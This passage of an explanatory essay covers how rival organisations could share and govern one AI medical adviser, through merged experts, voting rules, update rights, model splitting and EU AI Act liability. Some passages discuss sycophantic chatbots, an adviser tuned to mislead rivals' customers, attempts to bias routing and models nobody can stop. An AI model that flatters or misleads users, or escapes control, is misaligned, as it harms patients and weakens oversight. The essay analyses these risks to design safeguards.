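FlexOlmo started with a public model of seven billion weights and added seven experts for subjects such as news, code and mathematics. This raised the average score across 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24%, although the paper's abstract gives 41%. Removing the news expert lowered the quality of generated news articles and barely affected other tasks. No other expert had trained on the news data, so removing the news expert completely removed that data's influence.

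Keeping weights separate has drawbacks. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer as an ordinary seven-billion-weight model, though it scored 52.8, against 49.8 for an ordinary model with the same training budget. Some private data can also leak. Given the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, the combined model closely reproduced 0.7% of the continuations, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the data. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which formally limits what an expert can reveal.

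FlexOlmo's experts mainly add knowledge. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) used experts for later stages of training and found that changes in behaviour are harder to confine to one expert. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task when the shared layers were frozen and 46.4 when some of them were unfrozen. Their method therefore lets each expert's training change shared layers and averages those layers afterwards. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 45.3 for training on the new tasks in stages and 50.5 for repeating most of the training on everything.

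If an organisation withdraws after its weights have been averaged with others, traces of its influence remain in the shared layers. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping the full average after removing an expert unless complete removal is necessary. An insurer that wanted all its influence removed would need its weights taken out of the average as well.

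Safety can have its own expert too. In Morrison and colleagues' model, adding one raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0, and later replacing the coding expert changed the score by only 0.3. But a separate safety expert can also be removed, so the steward should own it and stop principals from switching it off. Dangerous knowledge can also go in separate experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) keeps these experts in a version for authorised users and leaves them out of the public version. The medical adviser could have a toxicology expert that is available to clinicians but not to patients.

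None of these experiments involved experts with opposite goals. A router can send a coding question to the coding expert, but a question about treatment suits both the hospital group's expert and the insurer's. If the router uses both, it blends their outputs, and the two owners are left to dispute how much weight each expert gets. Each owner in FlexOlmo trains its own router entry, so an insurer could try to get the router to send its expert more medical questions than it should.

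### Combining objectives as the model answers

The steward can also leave all the model's weights unchanged and use Chen and colleagues' common-agency method, in which the principals bid on each token. A change in the weight given to a principal then takes effect at once, without retraining.

Small reward models can steer a much larger model this way. When reward models with seven billion weights guided a model with 65 billion, the method scored 356 for its range of compromises, compared with 262 for the best alternative. Using a single reward model that takes the desired balance as an input, instead of separate ones, saved memory, but it cut the score from 261 to 177 in the smaller model. With three objectives, the method was worse than the alternative at trading harmlessness against humour.

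The number of principals also affects the result. Chen and colleagues prove that the outcome maximises the weighted sum of rewards minus penalties for moving away from the core model, and those penalties grow in proportion to the number of principals. If the principals' weights add up to 1, going from two principals to ten makes the pull towards the core five times as strong, so whoever trained the core gains influence as more organisations join.

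This method keeps the core's safety training in place, but high enough bids can still override it. Harmlessness can be one of the objectives, but the user chooses the weights, so a steward would need to set a minimum weight for it. The method also gives one answer at a time, so it achieves the gain from separate advisers only if the weights change with the organisation being served. If the hospital group and the insurer advise the same patient, they must again bargain over B.

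### Effects on people outside the agreement

Separate models can be better or worse for outsiders. In the earlier example of a scarce medicine, all three organisations scored telling patients to stock up (D) at 0.8, which made D the best shared answer. With separate advisers, the hospital group would choose T and the insurer would choose C, because each prefers that answer to D. Only the association's adviser would tell patients to stock up, so outsiders would lose less of the medicine.

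Keeping weights separate can be worse when rivals would otherwise restrain one another. If the insurer wanted its adviser to mislead other companies' customers, the hospital group could object to that update in a shared model but would have no say over the insurer's private adapter. The steward could apply Wojtowicz and colleagues' measure to outsiders, comparing their welfare with and without each private part, but would need evidence of what those people want.

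*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the harm an AI system can do to others when it acts for one party, for example by placing an order that affects a rival's revenue or workers' safety. The usual remedies are regulation before the harm and liability after it. Liability requires tracing the harm to somebody, which is difficult when a web page, a model and the authority given to the system all contributed. Separate adapters or experts would help a little, since the steward could log which one was active, but the common core would still be partly responsible for the answer.

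Patients might benefit from having several biased advisers to choose from. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of medical models funded by different drug companies. Suppose two drugs compete, and each company's adviser adds 0.2 to the true benefit of its own drug and subtracts 0.2 from its rival's. Averaging the two advisers' values then gives each drug's true benefit to the patient. Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted mix of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's goals, competition can leave the user about as well off as a perfectly aligned adviser would. In one version of the result, the user only has to try all the advisers and pick the best.

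In an experiment with opinion polls, a mix of language models' answers matched people's views better than any single model's did. The hospital group's bias towards costly treatment and the insurer's bias towards cheap treatment might likewise cancel out. But if both companies profit when patients take more drugs, no mix of their advisers removes that bias. Patients also rarely have the chance to compare advisers across many illnesses before choosing one.

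### Reasons to keep one model

One model takes less work to test. Three advisers need three sets of acceptance tests, and optional parts increase the number further. A model with seven experts that can each be on or off has 128 possible versions, and a safety result for one doesn't automatically hold for another.

Pooling data also helps wherever the principals agree on what counts as correct. The drug companies in MELLODDY kept private layers for their own tests but improved their predictions by training the rest of the model together. A small hospital with few cases of a rare disease has more to gain from shared weights than from a private expert trained only on those cases.

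One model can also treat the public consistently. With separate models, two patients with the same illness could get different advice because different organisations pay for their care. Differences in how a letter is formatted may be acceptable, but differences in what patients are told about a drug's risks are hard to defend. Shirali and colleagues note that a common policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

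Separate models may also tell each group what it already believes. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed people's views almost 50% more often than human judges did. Users trusted those chatbots more and preferred them, so an organisation that tuned its own adviser for customer satisfaction would have a reason to make it agreeable. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that replies written with AI help in online discussions strengthened existing views among like-minded people but had some moderating effect between opposing groups.

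This evidence is about flattery and political discussion, and a shared model can flatter each user separately too. A single model also concentrates influence. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* notes that chatbots often outperform professional debaters at changing people's political opinions, and that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average. If every patient used the same adviser, any bias in it would push them all in the same direction, and they would have no other adviser to compare it with.

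## Who should have the right to change the weights?

If every patient uses the same adviser, whoever can change its weights can change the advice all of them get. That power consists of several rights. The steward could hold all of them, or the hospital group, the insurer and the patients' association could divide them up.

### Six update rights

| Right | What it protects | How a holder could abuse it |
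|---|---|---|
| Propose an update | A principal's chance to correct a model that serves it badly | Swamping the others with proposals, or keeping options off the agenda if nobody else may propose |
| Inspect an update, its data and its test results | The others' chance to find hidden faults | Learning a rival's secrets |
| Approve an update | The principals' control over what patients see | Approving something that harms people without a vote |
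| Block an update | A minority's most important interests | Holding up a useful update to win a concession on something else |
| Reverse an update | Everybody, if the tests missed a fault | Undoing a decision after losing the vote |
| Leave with a copy | A principal whose interests the others ignore | Taking what the others paid for and competing with them |

The right to propose changes can decide the outcome even when everybody votes. Suppose the adviser currently recommends the cheaper treatment (C), and two of the three principals must approve any change. The hospital group and the patients' association would both rather have the adviser recommend the costly treatment (T) or set out both options (B) than recommend C, so either change would pass. If only the steward may propose a change, and only once, the steward chooses between T and B. If only the insurer may propose one, the adviser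 will keep recommending C.

Whoever writes an update shouldn't be the only one who decides whether to adopt it. *FedReady* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents that prepare organisations for federated learning. The agents can propose code and ways of preparing data, but they cannot accept their own proposals or admit new participants.

Rivals can't easily inspect each other's updates because the data behind an update may be a trade secret. *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) assigns inspection to an independent verifier, which repeats selected measurements on its own trusted data. A separate component then accepts the update, reduces its influence or quarantines it. The insurer could let such a verifier see its training examples without showing them to the hospital group.

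The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a similar division within a single company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. For a shared model, assurance should go to somebody who neither proposed the update nor trained it.

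### One steward or a vote

A single steward can act quickly and apply one aggregation rule consistently. The principals have to trust it, though, and any of them may try to influence it privately.

A majority vote removes that dependence but lets the hospital group and the association overrule the insurer every time. Rules that compensate past losers can reduce this problem over many decisions, but they don't help with a single decision that matters more than all the rest.

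Requiring unanimity protects the insurer from that outcome, but it also preserves whatever the adviser already does. If the adviser currently recommends T, the hospital group will block any change. If it recommends C, the insurer will. If it sets out both options, the insurer will block a change to T and the other two will block a change to C. Any of the three answers is therefore permanent once it is in place, so whoever trains the first version decides which one patients get.

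Vetoes also block more updates as the group grows. If each principal independently objects to one update in ten, a group of three will approve 73% of updates and a group of ten only 35%.

### How much power a vote carries

Principals that contribute unequal amounts may want unequal votes. Suppose the hospital group has 50 votes, the insurer 30 and the association 20, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The insurer has 10 more votes than the association, but the two are equally powerful.

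The Banzhaf index shows why by counting how often each member is critical to a combination that can pass a proposal, meaning that the proposal would fail if that member dropped out. Here three combinations can win: the hospital group with the insurer, the hospital group with the association, and all three together. The hospital group is critical in all three. The insurer is critical only in the first and the association only in the second, because when all three agree, either the insurer or the association could drop out and the proposal would still pass. The hospital group therefore has three of the five critical positions (60%), and the others have one each (20%).

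Small changes to the votes or the quota can have large effects:

| Votes: hospital group, insurer, association | Votes needed | Hospital group's power | Insurer's power | Association's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 51 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 49, 31, 20 | 51 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 71 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 81 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Moving one vote from the hospital group to the insurer gives all three equal power, because any two can then win. Raising the quota to 71 means the association's votes can never change the result. An organisation should work out how much power its votes would carry before it accepts them in return for its data or money.

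The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but some combinations of real principals are more likely than others. The hospital group and the association agree about the costly treatment, so the insurer's vote will hardly ever be critical on that question. The insurer may have more influence on questions about running costs, where the hospital group could side with it.

### Deadlock and emergencies

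The hospital group has 50 votes and the other two organisations have 30 and 20, so the hospital group cannot pass a change alone and the others cannot pass one without it. If they disagree, the current version stays. Whoever likes that version best then has no reason to compromise, even if medical knowledge has changed and everybody agrees that the adviser needs retraining.

The principals could agree on a fallback in advance. For example, after two failed votes on a disputed treatment, the adviser would set out both options until the principals reached agreement. This fallback is worth 0.5 to each principal, so none could gain much more than the others by stalling. For disputes without an obvious compromise, each side could submit one final proposal to an independent arbitrator, who must choose one without changing it. An extreme proposal would probably lose, so both sides would have a reason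 to make moderate proposals.

Some changes are too urgent to put to a vote. If a regulator withdraws a drug that the adviser still recommends, the steward should be able to switch off the affected answers immediately or return to a version that the principals have already approved. New training should still need approval, even when somebody calls it a safety fix, because it can change far more than the fault it is meant to correct.

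A principal that has just lost a vote may be tempted to use emergency powers to get around the result. If the insurer could suspend any answer by calling it unsafe, it could suspend T. To guard against this, the rules could require an independent clinician to confirm each suspension within a day, and end the suspension after two weeks unless the principals vote to extend it. The clinician should also check any restored version for old faults.

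### Commitments that no ordinary vote may change

A majority that can change the voting rules can remove every other protection. The hospital group and the association could vote to expel the insurer, or to stop showing it test results. The agreement should therefore prevent an ordinary vote from changing the voting rules, inspection rights, records of updates or terms of exit.

The same applies to prohibitions on severe harm. Even a unanimous vote doesn't protect outsiders. All three principals would gain if the adviser told their patients to stock up on a scarce medicine, so all three would vote for it. Somebody outside the group would have to stop them, such as a patient-safety body with a veto over a short list of subjects.

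Permanent rules can also preserve mistakes. A ban on recommending a particular drug might be right today and harmful in five years. It is safer to make a general prohibition permanent, such as a ban on advice that clinicians know to be dangerous, and let current clinical guidelines supply the details. Changing the prohibition could require the consent of every principal and the outside body, plus a delay of several months so that patients and regulators can object.

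### Enforcing shared control

A voting rule achieves little if one of the steward's engineers can load unapproved weights. The simplest safeguard is a digital signature: each principal signs the fingerprint of a version it has approved, and the servers run only versions with enough signatures. Software companies already protect ordinary updates in much the same way. But whoever controls the servers could remove this check, and it doesn't stop anyone who has the weights from running them elsewhere.

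Trusted hardware addresses part of this problem. A special processor keeps the weights in a sealed area and produces a signed statement of which program it is running. It could enforce a majority rule by requiring signatures from any two of three principals before accepting an update. The principals then have to trust the chip's security and its manufacturer.

Another approach gives nobody a complete model. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, asked whether two parties could train a model so that each had to consent to every use of it. In their scheme, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Each training step works as follows:

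1. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob.
2. Bob runs it through his layers, computes the loss and adjusts his weights.
3. Bob sends back the gradient that Alice needs, and she adjusts hers.

Either party can stop the process by refusing to take part. The security of this veto depends on how much training one party would need to rebuild the other's layers. Martic and colleagues tested this by resetting one layer at a time in trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, then retraining them with full access to the data or the game. In many settings, recovering all of the original performance took about 40% as much training as the original. Recovering most of it often took much less, so a rival that would settle for a slightly worse model might not be deterred. These figures are upper limits, because an attacker might find a faster method.

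The number of missing weights had little effect on how hard a model was to restore. The game-playing agents were harder to restore than the image classifiers, because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and so cannot generate useful experience to learn from. Giving one type of agent the experience saved from its original training made it much easier to restore. Saved conversations with the medical adviser would probably help a rival in the same way, so the principals would need to control access to those too.

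Splitting the model's layers between organisations is a blunt way to enforce update rights. If the insurer held some of the layers, it could shut down the adviser for every patient by switching off its servers, a far greater power than blocking an update. It could also retrain its layers without telling anyone, and the others would need to keep testing the complete model to notice.

Secure computation can prevent secret changes of this kind, but it requires far more computation. In secure multiparty computation, each party holds numbers that don't reveal the weights on their own. A weight of 0.20 might be split into shares of 0.75, −0.35 and −0.20, which add up to the original. The parties can calculate with their shares without revealing them, but every multiplication requires extra work and communication. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and several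 parties can share the key. Martic and colleagues (2018) put the extra computation at more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption, and ruled out both for training large networks. Later methods may be faster, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists shared model governance as an open problem and describes many of the tools it surveys as hypothetical and speculative.

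### Models that nobody can copy

A newer version of splitting makes stolen pieces incompatible with one another. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers a network in which each participant runs a few consecutive layers. A participant could collect every piece by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To guard against this, neighbouring participants regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out.

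For example, suppose a model has two weights. The first multiplies the input by 2 and the second multiplies that result by 5, so the output is 10 times the input. Multiplying the first weight by 4 and dividing the second by 4 gives 8 and 1.25, and the output is still 10 times the input. But somebody who combined the old first weight with the new second one would get only 2.5 times the input. The real system uses large random grids of numbers instead of the 4. For a Llama model with a billion weights, each grid has about 4.2 million entries.

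When Long and colleagues combined pieces of that model from different times, the result was no better than an untrained model. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to the time taken to answer and 10% to memory use. These increases are small enough to be practical, but the tests were simulations on single machines.

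The scheme doesn't suit three rivals very well. It assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the computers. With only three participants, each might run a third of the model, and two working together would run most of it.

The design that Long and colleagues describe also removes some update rights to protect others. They acknowledge that nobody can inspect or disable the weights, which rules out some safety checks and could help people run harmful services. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results. That would help to detect faults, but somebody must still be able to stop the model.

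*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training at several sites under one coordinator from training by a community with no coordinator. Without a coordinator, there may be no obvious party to hold accountable and no obvious way to switch the model off. No training system was fully decentralised when the paper was written. If the model gives medical advice, a steward that can stop it is worth some loss of independence.

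### Leaving with a copy

In most joint businesses, the assets have to be divided when a partner leaves. Model weights can be copied, so a principal can leave with a complete copy while the others keep theirs. A principal therefore loses little by leaving, which gives more bargaining power to any principal that threatens to leave.

Suppose the shared adviser sets out both options and is worth £5 million to the insurer. An adviser of its own that recommended the cheaper treatment would be worth £9 million before costs. Training a comparable model from scratch costs £10 million, and adapting and running it costs another £1 million. The table shows what the insurer would gain by leaving, using the 40% and 60% found in the two experiments as rough guides to the cost of rebuilding a model:

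| What the insurer can take | Cost of its own adviser | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy | £1 million | £8 million |
| Part of a split model, with 40% of training to repeat | £5 million | £4 million |
| Incompatible pieces, with 60% of training to repeat | £7 million | £2 million |
| Nothing | £11 million | −£2 million |

The insurer gets £5 million from staying, and leaving is worth more than that only if it leaves with a full copy. The other organisations would then have to offer it at least another £3 million in money or influence to keep it. In the remaining three cases, its threat to leave isn't credible, and the other organisations can ignore it more safely.

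A right to leave with a copy therefore protects participants in the minority. The hospital group and the association would be less willing to outvote the insurer on everything if the insurer could take a copy of the model and leave. But the same right weakens the reason to invest. Long and colleagues argue that contributors cannot recover the cost of training if any participant can take the weights and use them without paying. A principal might wait for the others to finance a major improvement, then leave with the improved model.

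The agreement could limit this by requiring six months' notice, or by giving a leaver the last version it helped to pay for. The agreement should also exclude the others' private adapters from the leaver's copy. Even with these terms, the other organisations can no longer test the copy, reverse its updates or correct a dangerous dose, and the patients who use it may not know that it has separated from the shared adviser.

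A copy also loses value if nobody maintains it. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examined 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models for others to download. Only 8.5% had any discussion comments or proposed changes, and most models quickly became obsolete. Many of these were probably experiments nobody meant to maintain, so an insurer with a paid technical team should do better. Even so, the insurer would have to pay the whole cost of upkeep, which three principals had previously shared.

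### Who controls a federation?

In federated learning, each organisation keeps its own data, but the organisations don't necessarily share control of the model. Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025) consulted 15 experts from health, finance and energy for *The governance of federated learning* and concluded that whoever runs the central server has considerable power. That party combines the updates, sets the schedule and handles security, and may also influence who owns the result. They also observe that the organisation that starts a collaboration usually ends up in control, because it largely decides how the others take part.

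One study describes three choices that shape how a federation is governed: whether the participants compete or collaborate over data, whether a central server coordinates the training, and who owns the model. It examined four mature projects. Three were health consortia with shared ownership, which it classed as collaborative, and the fourth was Google's keyboard, which Google runs itself. The study therefore offers little evidence that a consortium can govern a model for organisations with conflicting goals. For competitors, it suggests a neutral party with no stake in the model, such as a financial regulator for a group of banks.

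They also expect disputes over what each member deserves. Once a model is nearly as accurate as it can get, each new participant improves it very little, so the founders may argue that newcomers should get less. If votes followed contributions to accuracy, a patients' association that joined late would have almost no say, even if its members depended heavily on the model's advice. It would be fairer to pay members for their data and allocate votes separately.

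Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, argue that federated learning spreads out the computation but leaves the model with whoever convened the training. They distinguish consent to training from control over the resulting model. In one example, 15 British choirs agreed to let people train models on their recordings, and a steward looked after the data. But the choirs don't decide who may adapt the model or what happens to it after the exhibition it was made for. In another, artists in a cooperative can withdraw their work from a shared archive, but they have no equivalent option for a model trained on it.

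The criticism applies to how people usually set up federated learning, and a contract can avoid the problem. For instance, the drug companies that trained OpenFold3 together own the resulting weights. They had lawyers, valuable data and the option of staying out. A small patients' association has less bargaining power and can't easily withdraw its contribution later, so it should settle its rights over the model before it hands over any data.

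### Who is legally responsible in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the provider of a model or system, usually the organisation that first puts it on the market. A principal that changes the weights can become a provider too. The test for this is different for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which are systems for uses that the Act regulates more strictly.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when modifying a general-purpose model makes an organisation a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and exceeding a third creates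 an assumption that they have. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. An adapter for discharge letters would fall far below either threshold.

Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), adds that a new provider's duties cover only its modification. The threshold applies only to outside modifiers. Further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's life, however large it is. The same update could therefore have different legal effects depending on who makes it. If the insurer ran a very large training job itself, it might become a provider, whereas a steward that had built the original model would remain the provider after the same training.

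According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually either the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the contracts and circumstances. If the consortium is the provider, the insurer could share responsibility for an update it voted against. The principals' contract should therefore name the intended provider and state who pays if an update breaks the rules.

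The medical adviser may also be a high-risk system, for example if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 25*, as amended in 2026, an outside party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new high-risk purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still give the new provider technical documentation, a description of known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

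Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that planned changes don't count if the provider described and assessed them in advance. The three principals could therefore include their expected updates in the first assessment, along with limits on how much the adviser's behaviour may change.

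Much remains unclear when several organisations make changes. Ten small updates, none substantial alone, might together transform the adviser. Schnurr suggests periodic checks of the combined effect, but otherwise recommends leaving routine updates outside the rule. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach. Schnurr also finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider what it has changed, so the principals would have to put one in their contract.

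Responsibility is also hard to assign when several organisations modify the system in turn. If the hospital group substantially modifies the adviser and the insurer then does the same, the insurer becomes a provider. Article 25 releases the provider that first put the system on the market, but it doesn't explicitly mention a provider in between, such as the hospital group. Merging makes responsibility even harder to assign, because three updates could each be harmless and become a substantial modification only when the steward combines them. The steward would be the obvious party to hold responsible, but it might have combined them because the principals voted for the merge.

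Separate systems can affect one another too. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a risk score from one company's system to set the alarms in another's. A routine update to the first system makes its scores more accurate but changes what they mean, so the second system performs worse even though nobody has modified it.

*Article 96* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the guidelines were still being prepared, and legislators had agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028. Until the guidelines establish who is responsible for a combined update, the principals would be safest with one named provider that applies every change itself and can refuse any update that would break the law, even if the vote approved it.
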